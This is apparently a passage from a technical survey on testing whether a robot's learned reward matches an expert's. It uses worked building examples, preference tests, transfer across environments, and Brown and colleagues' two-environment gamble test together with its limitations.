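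Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) prove an upper bound on the number of demonstrations needed for such a guarantee when the expert makes mistakes, in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method requests demonstrations likely to show whether any single action loses ε(1 − γ) or more, the same threshold that guarantees a total loss of at most ε. The bound is very loose: it is about 7 million demonstrations for a task with five states and two actions, with ε = 0.5, γ = 0.9, β = 1 and a 5% chance of error. In practice, a version of the method reached zero regret within 50 single-action demonstrations on random grids of 100 squares. The proof assumes that β is known, and both the proof and the experiments cover only finite tasks.

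### Asking people about the robot's behaviour

Recent work on physical robots mostly skips the reward function and asks people to judge what the robots do. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) had evaluators at seven universities choose their own tasks and run two policies one after the other, without knowing which was which. The evaluators then said which did better. From 612 comparisons of seven policies, the researchers computed a ranking that accounts for task difficulty. This ranking was closer than a conventional evaluation's to the one they got by running every policy on every task. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) collects similar judgments from videos of simulated robots, and reports that people answered more accurately when they had to explain their choice in writing.

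A ranking doesn't show whether even the best policy is good enough. To get closer to an answer, a tester could add the expert, steering the robot remotely, as an eighth policy. She could then estimate how often evaluators prefer the expert's runs to the robot's own, though only in the situations the evaluators chose to try.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of scoring robot behaviour and finds that the easier a score is to obtain, the less it tends to reveal about the task. Human judgments are closest to what people want, but they are time-consuming, expensive and sometimes inconsistent. Researchers therefore often use them to train a cheaper automatic judge, which may be wrong about behaviour unlike its training examples.

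If the answers are inconsistent, the tester can set a pass mark below 100%. Muslimani and colleagues prove a related result for learning a reward. If some reward fits all the correct answers and people are right more often than wrong on every pair, then, in the limit, maximising a smooth version of their agreement score gives the same best reward with noisy answers as with correct ones. Suppose a person answers 100 questions, with a 10% chance of a mistake on each. A robot that shares the person's true preferences matches about 90 answers and reaches a pass mark of 85 about 96% of the time. One whose preferences differ on ten of the questions matches about 82 and still passes about 20% of the time.

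People may also disagree because they want different things. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) groups users with similar preferences and learns one reward for each group. A tester could likewise build a separate test for each group, and a robot might pass one and fail another.

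## Does passing in one environment show anything about another?

Every certificate so far covers a single environment. A robot that moves to another building keeps the same reward but faces different choices, and it may make some of them badly.

Suppose a second building is like the one with the flooded floor, except that the dry route has two more dry places between S and D2. By the expert's weights, the dry route is now worth 1.81 and the short one is still worth −1.90. The careful robot passed the exact test in the first building, but by its weights the short route is worth 2.6, so it goes through the hazard in the second. By the expert's weights, that is 3.71 worse than taking the dry route. A robot whose other weights equal the expert's matches the expert in the first building if its hazard weight is below −2.8, but in the second only if it is below about −5.9.

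A tester could have predicted this with a preference question in the first building. Waiting two steps at D2 gives the same feature counts as the longer dry route, and the careful robot prefers the hazard to that wait. This question produced a false negative in the first building, because an aligned robot never waits there, but it is the right question for a tester who cares about both buildings.

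### Directions that an environment can't reveal

Some errors don't show up in the first building whatever the tester asks. Every trajectory there satisfies

dry + hazard + 10 × goal = 10,

where each term is a discounted feature count. Adding a multiple of (1, 1, 10) to a robot's weights therefore changes the value of every trajectory by the same amount, and the robot's choices stay the same. If we add −2 times this to the expert's weights, we get (−3, −12, −10). A robot with these weights dislikes the goal, but it passes with exactly the expert's scores, 6.48 and 1.80, and answers every preference question about this building as the expert would.

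Suppose a third building has a side exit at D2 that ends the episode without the robot reaching the goal. Leaving is worth −3 to this robot and continuing is worth −12, so it leaves and loses 9 under the expert's reward.

Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this in their Theorem 1. The differences in feature counts between all pairs of trajectories in one environment have a span, which is everything that scaling and adding those differences can produce. If the difference in feature counts between two trajectories in a second environment is outside this span, then some reward agrees with the expert's on every comparison in the first environment and disagrees on at least one in the second.

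To prove this, take a difference from the second environment that lies outside the span and subtract its projection onto the span. The remainder, u, is at right angles to every difference in the first environment, so adding any multiple of u to the expert's weights changes no comparison there. But u is not at right angles to every difference in the second environment, so adding a large enough multiple with the right sign reverses a comparison there. In the example, u is (1, 1, 10), and adding any multiple below −1 makes the robot leave by the side exit.

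The theorem doesn't show that the robot will misbehave, because the reversed comparison might be between two bad trajectories that the robot would never follow. It also doesn't cover every failure. For example, the careful robot fails on the longer dry route, even though that route satisfies the same equation as the original one and adds no new direction.

Larian and colleagues illustrate the problem with two small grids of white and grey squares that have the same reward but different layouts and goal positions. Every reward consistent with optimal behaviour in the first grid is also consistent with it in the second, but not vice versa. Feedback from the first grid is therefore enough for both, while a learner taught only in the second may fail in the first. In 200 random layouts of six squares, the range of consistent rewards varied widely and was usually larger in layouts with more grey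 squares.

The problem is worse if a reward can also depend on where an action leads. Skalse and Abate prove that for any reward, there is another that can't be told apart from it in the training environment but can take any value for actions whose outcomes change in a new environment. In the first building, the short route always leads to water, so nothing there constrains the robot's reward for taking that route and arriving somewhere dry, which could happen once somebody fixes the leak.

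### Choosing environments that reveal more

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows how changing the environment can help reveal what an agent values. In its example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square, x. The agent may value only x, or it may also place a small value on another square, y. After the walls are moved, the agent's path shows that it also values y. Another layout shows that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four steps away.

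Larian and colleagues choose environments systematically. Their method, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), extends SCOT to many environments. It lists all the inequalities that feedback in the available environments could reveal. It then repeatedly picks the environment that reveals the most inequalities not yet covered, until it has covered the whole list. Within the chosen environments, it selects pieces of feedback the same way.

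The experiments tested HSCOT on ordinary 6 by 6 grids and on grids with lava. Each run used 50 environments with the same reward and held out 10 of them, and all runs were repeated with 10 random seeds. The baseline used the same number of queries but chose feedback uniformly at random across the training environments. In the held-out ordinary grids, the rewards learned with HSCOT led to no regret with any of four kinds of feedback, while uniform choice led to substantially more regret with each. In the lava grids, HSCOT's regret was near zero and uniform choice again did worse. In one full set of 50 lava layouts, emergency stops left an average regret of 0.188, and the other three kinds of feedback left none.

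HSCOT also used fewer environments on average than uniform choice. With demonstrations in the ordinary grids, it needed 4.3, compared with 5.2 for uniform choice. With emergency stops in the lava grids, it needed 12, compared with 15.

These results are about teaching a reward, where the teacher supplies the right answers and the learner picks one reward that fits them. A tester faces a robot whose reward is already fixed, so she must consider every reward that would pass. She can still choose environments the same way, because the ones that reveal the most inequalities to a learner are also the ones where a robot's right answers rule out the most rewards.

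Results from held-out environments apply only to environments generated in the same way. If a robot acts optimally in all ten randomly generated environments, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that it does so in at least 74% of environments generated that way.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) bounds the loss of a learner that watches an expert in some environments and then acts in a new one. The bound has two terms, the first of which is roughly inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. The second depends on how much the new environment relies on directions that none of the available environments reveal, and only a better set of environments can reduce it.

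The learner was also tested in 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations from a varied set. The worst loss averaged 0.126 when the learner chose the most informative environments from the start, 0.196 when it took them in turn, and 0.244 when it stayed in one.

From a set of 100 mazes, the learner often chose unsolvable ones. If walls block every goal and the expert wanders at random, the learner can infer that the expert values all the reachable squares equally. A useful test environment therefore doesn't need to resemble the robot's future work. But this inference relies on the expert randomising in a known way, because a strictly rational robot that is indifferent between actions could choose any of them.

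### A known set of environments

A tester who knows all the environments in advance can design one test for the whole set. Brown and colleagues suggest computing the aligned reward polytope of each environment and passing only weights that lie in all of them. In practice, this means combining the inequalities into one list. For the three buildings, the list is:

- 1.71d − 0.9h − 0.081g > 0, at S in the first and third buildings;
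- 3.095d − 0.9h − 0.220g > 0, at S in the building with the longer route;
- −0.9d + 0.09g > 0, at D2 in all three;
- 0.9g > 0, at D2 in the building with the side exit.

The first inequality is redundant because it equals the second plus 1.539 times the third. The table shows the scores on the other three.

| Weights | Longer route | Staying at D2 | Side exit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's, (−1, −10, 10) | 3.71 | 1.80 | 9.00 | pass |
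| Careful, (−1, −5, 10) | −0.79 | 1.80 | 9.00 | fail |
| Goal-averse, (−3, −12, −10) | 3.71 | 1.80 | −9.00 | fail |

A pass proves alignment in every building on the list, under the same conditions as the single-environment test. If the robot reports its weights, the tester still needs only one query.

She can also find out which other buildings the certificate covers. With three dry places on the long route, the inequality at S is the second one above plus 0.729 times the third, so any robot that passes is aligned there too. With five dry places, the list no longer implies the inequality at S. A robot whose other weights equal the expert's would need a hazard weight below about −7.2 to satisfy it.

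As the set of buildings grows, fewer rewards pass. If the set includes dry routes of every length from two to eight places, and the robot's other weights equal the expert's, its hazard weight must lie between about −10.4 and −9.4. A preference test with this range was too strict for a single building, but the robot must fall within the range to be aligned across all these buildings.

### Two environments for all the others

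If the tester can't list the environments, she can try to show that the robot's reward R′ is close to the expert's reward R in every state. Brown and colleagues prove (Lemma 2) that if R and R′ differ by at most ε(1 − γ)/2 in every state, a robot that is optimal under R′ loses at most ε as measured by R. This bound holds in any environment with those states and discount γ.

The proof uses the same bound as for an approximately fitted reward: a difference of at most δ in every state changes the value of any policy by at most δ/(1 − γ), which is ε/2 here. Let π∗ be the expert's optimal policy and π′ the robot's, and write V(π, R) for the value of a policy under a reward. From any starting state,

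V(π∗, R) ≤ V(π∗, R′) + ε/2 ≤ V(π′, R′) + ε/2 ≤ V(π′, R) + ε.

The middle step holds because π′ is the best policy under the robot's own reward. The argument does not depend on the transition probabilities, so it holds in every environment.

The two rewards must be on the same scale. Brown and colleagues use Amin and Singh's normalisation, which subtracts the lowest reward and divides by the range, so the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1. Their printed formula subtracts the highest reward instead, which would give values from −1 to 0, but the rest of their proof uses the correct 0-to-1 scale.

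Their Theorem 2 then gives a way to test whether the robot's reward is close enough by observing its policy in just two environments. In both, the robot can never leave the expert's best and worst states. In every other state, it can either stay where it is or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability α and to the worst with probability 1 − α.

In the first environment, α is the expert's normalised reward for the state minus ε(1 − γ)/2. In the second, α is that reward plus ε(1 − γ)/2. Values below 0 are set to 0, and values above 1 are set to 1. To pass, the robot must choose to stay in every state of the first environment and to gamble in every state of the second.

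Suppose ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, so the margin is 0.05. A state with a normalised reward of 0.6 then has gambles of 0.55 and 0.65. The table shows what two robots do if they agree with the expert about the best and worst states.

| Robot's normalised reward for the state | Staying forever | Gamble at 0.55 | Gamble at 0.65 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 6.20 | 5.57 | 6.47 | stays, then gambles: pass |
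| 0.70 | 7.00 | 5.65 | 6.55 | stays both times: fail |

The test also works if the robot might disagree about which states are best and worst. Let b and m be the robot's own rewards for the expert's best and worst states, and α₁ and α₂ the two gambles for some other state s. A pass means that

α₁b + (1 − α₁)m ≤ R′(s) ≤ α₂b + (1 − α₂)m.

The right side exceeds the left by (α₂ − α₁)(b − m), which therefore can't be negative. Since α₂ is larger than α₁, b is at least as large as m, and R′(s) lies between m and b. The expert's best and worst states are therefore also the robot's best and worst. Subtracting m and dividing by b − m shows that the robot's normalised reward for s is between α₁ and α₂, as Lemma 2 requires.

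The division fails if b = m. The robot then has the same reward in every state and can pass by chance, like a robot with the all-zero reward. Theorem 2 as stated doesn't exclude this robot, but Amin and Singh exclude constant rewards and point out that no series of environments can rule them out.

### Fewer queries than learning the reward

Amin and Singh use similar gambles to discover an unknown reward. They first find the agent's best state. Each environment offers the agent choices between many pairs of states at once, which halves the number of candidates. They find the worst state the same way. A binary search then adjusts the gambles for all the other states at once. With d states and precision ε, the number of environments grows in proportion to log(d/ε).

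For 1,024 states and a precision of 0.05, this takes 24 environments: ten to find the best state, ten to find the worst and four for the binary search. The tester needs only two for any number of states, because she already knows what the rewards should be and only has to check them.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) reduces the number to about log(1/ε) for a learner that can add its own known rewards to each task. The paper also shows that when the learner doesn't choose the tasks, but a person demonstrates the right behaviour after every significant mistake, the number of such mistakes grows at most in proportion to d² log(d/ε). This guarantee is for a robot that keeps learning, and doesn't help a tester certify one that has stopped.

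### What the two-environment test requires

Theorem 2 assumes that the robot is rational and works out a new optimal policy for each environment, using that environment's transition probabilities and discount. A cloned policy can't do this because it has no reward to plan with. The test also can't detect a robot that plans with the wrong discount, since the choice between staying and gambling is the same for any discount above zero. A robot with the expert's exact rewards and a discount of 0.1 would pass, but in a building where the only way to the goal is through the hazard, it would stay at S forever and lose 8.1.

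The tester must also be free to build any environment. No real building would send a robot to the goal with probability 0.55, and into the water otherwise, from every location. She could build such an environment in a simulator, but the results would carry over only if the robot behaves there as it would at work.

Amin and Singh call this much control unrealistic. They also tested a learner that could only move walls in a 10 by 10 maze, where the highest reward was 10. With the best single maze they found, the estimated reward was wrong by more than 5 in at least one square. After 25 mazes chosen one at a time for the information they would give, the largest error averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random.

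Each of the two queries requires a complete policy. With 10,000 states, the two policies contain 19,996 choices for the tester to check. If the robot is rational, one sampled action per choice is enough, because a rational robot takes only actions that are optimal under its own reward. But sampled actions don't reveal the complete policy of a robot that randomises, so by Proposition 1 they can't rule out rare slips.

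The theorem covers only environments with the same states. A new kind of floor is a new state, so the robot's reward for it is untested. As with EPIC, the end of an episode also has to count as a state with reward 0. Otherwise, a robot whose rewards are each 3 higher than the expert's would pass.

The tolerance is also in normalised units. The expert's rewards range over 20 points, so ε = 1 allows a loss of 20 points, which is more than any policy can lose in the first building. To limit the loss to half a point, the tester would need a margin of 0.00125 instead of 0.05.

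The margin also depends on the discount. For ε = 1, it is 0.05 when γ = 0.9 and 0.005 when γ = 0.99, and it shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. The theorem is meant to cover environments with different discounts, but two fixed test environments have a fixed margin. The robot with a reward of 0.62 passes the test for γ = 0.9. But in an environment with γ = 0.99, it chooses staying over a gamble of 0.615 and loses about 1.5 by the expert's reward. The tester therefore has to choose the highest discount she wants to cover and set the margin for it.

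### Does failing prove misalignment?

A robot can fail this test and still be aligned at the chosen tolerance. Suppose that the robot with a reward of 0.70 agrees with the expert about every other state. Its error of 0.1 affects the comparison between two policies only when one of them is in that state and the other isn't. Both start in the same place, so when γ = 0.9 the robot loses at most

0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.9

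in any environment. It is aligned for ε = 1, but it fails. Lemma 2 allows for a robot that underrates the states on the expert's best path and overrates the ones on its own, and this robot makes only one of those errors. Theorem 2 says that the test "determines" alignment, but the proof covers only robots that pass.

By the expert's reward, staying is worth 6.0 and the gamble at 0.65 is worth 6.45, so a robot that always stays fails the test and loses 0.45 in the test environment. This proves only that the robot is misaligned for tolerances ε below 0.45. If a rational robot with a non-constant reward passes, it is proven to be aligned for ε = 1.

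The tester could add a second pair of environments with wider gambles, such as 0.48 and 0.72 for this state. A robot that always stays when offered 0.72 loses 1.08, which proves it is misaligned for ε = 1. The result is inconclusive for a robot that answers correctly in the wider pair but not in the narrower one.

The test can't check exact alignment. When ε = 0, the two environments are identical, but to pass, the robot has to stay in one and gamble in the other. A robot with a deterministic policy acts the same way in both, so it fails even if its reward is exactly the expert's.
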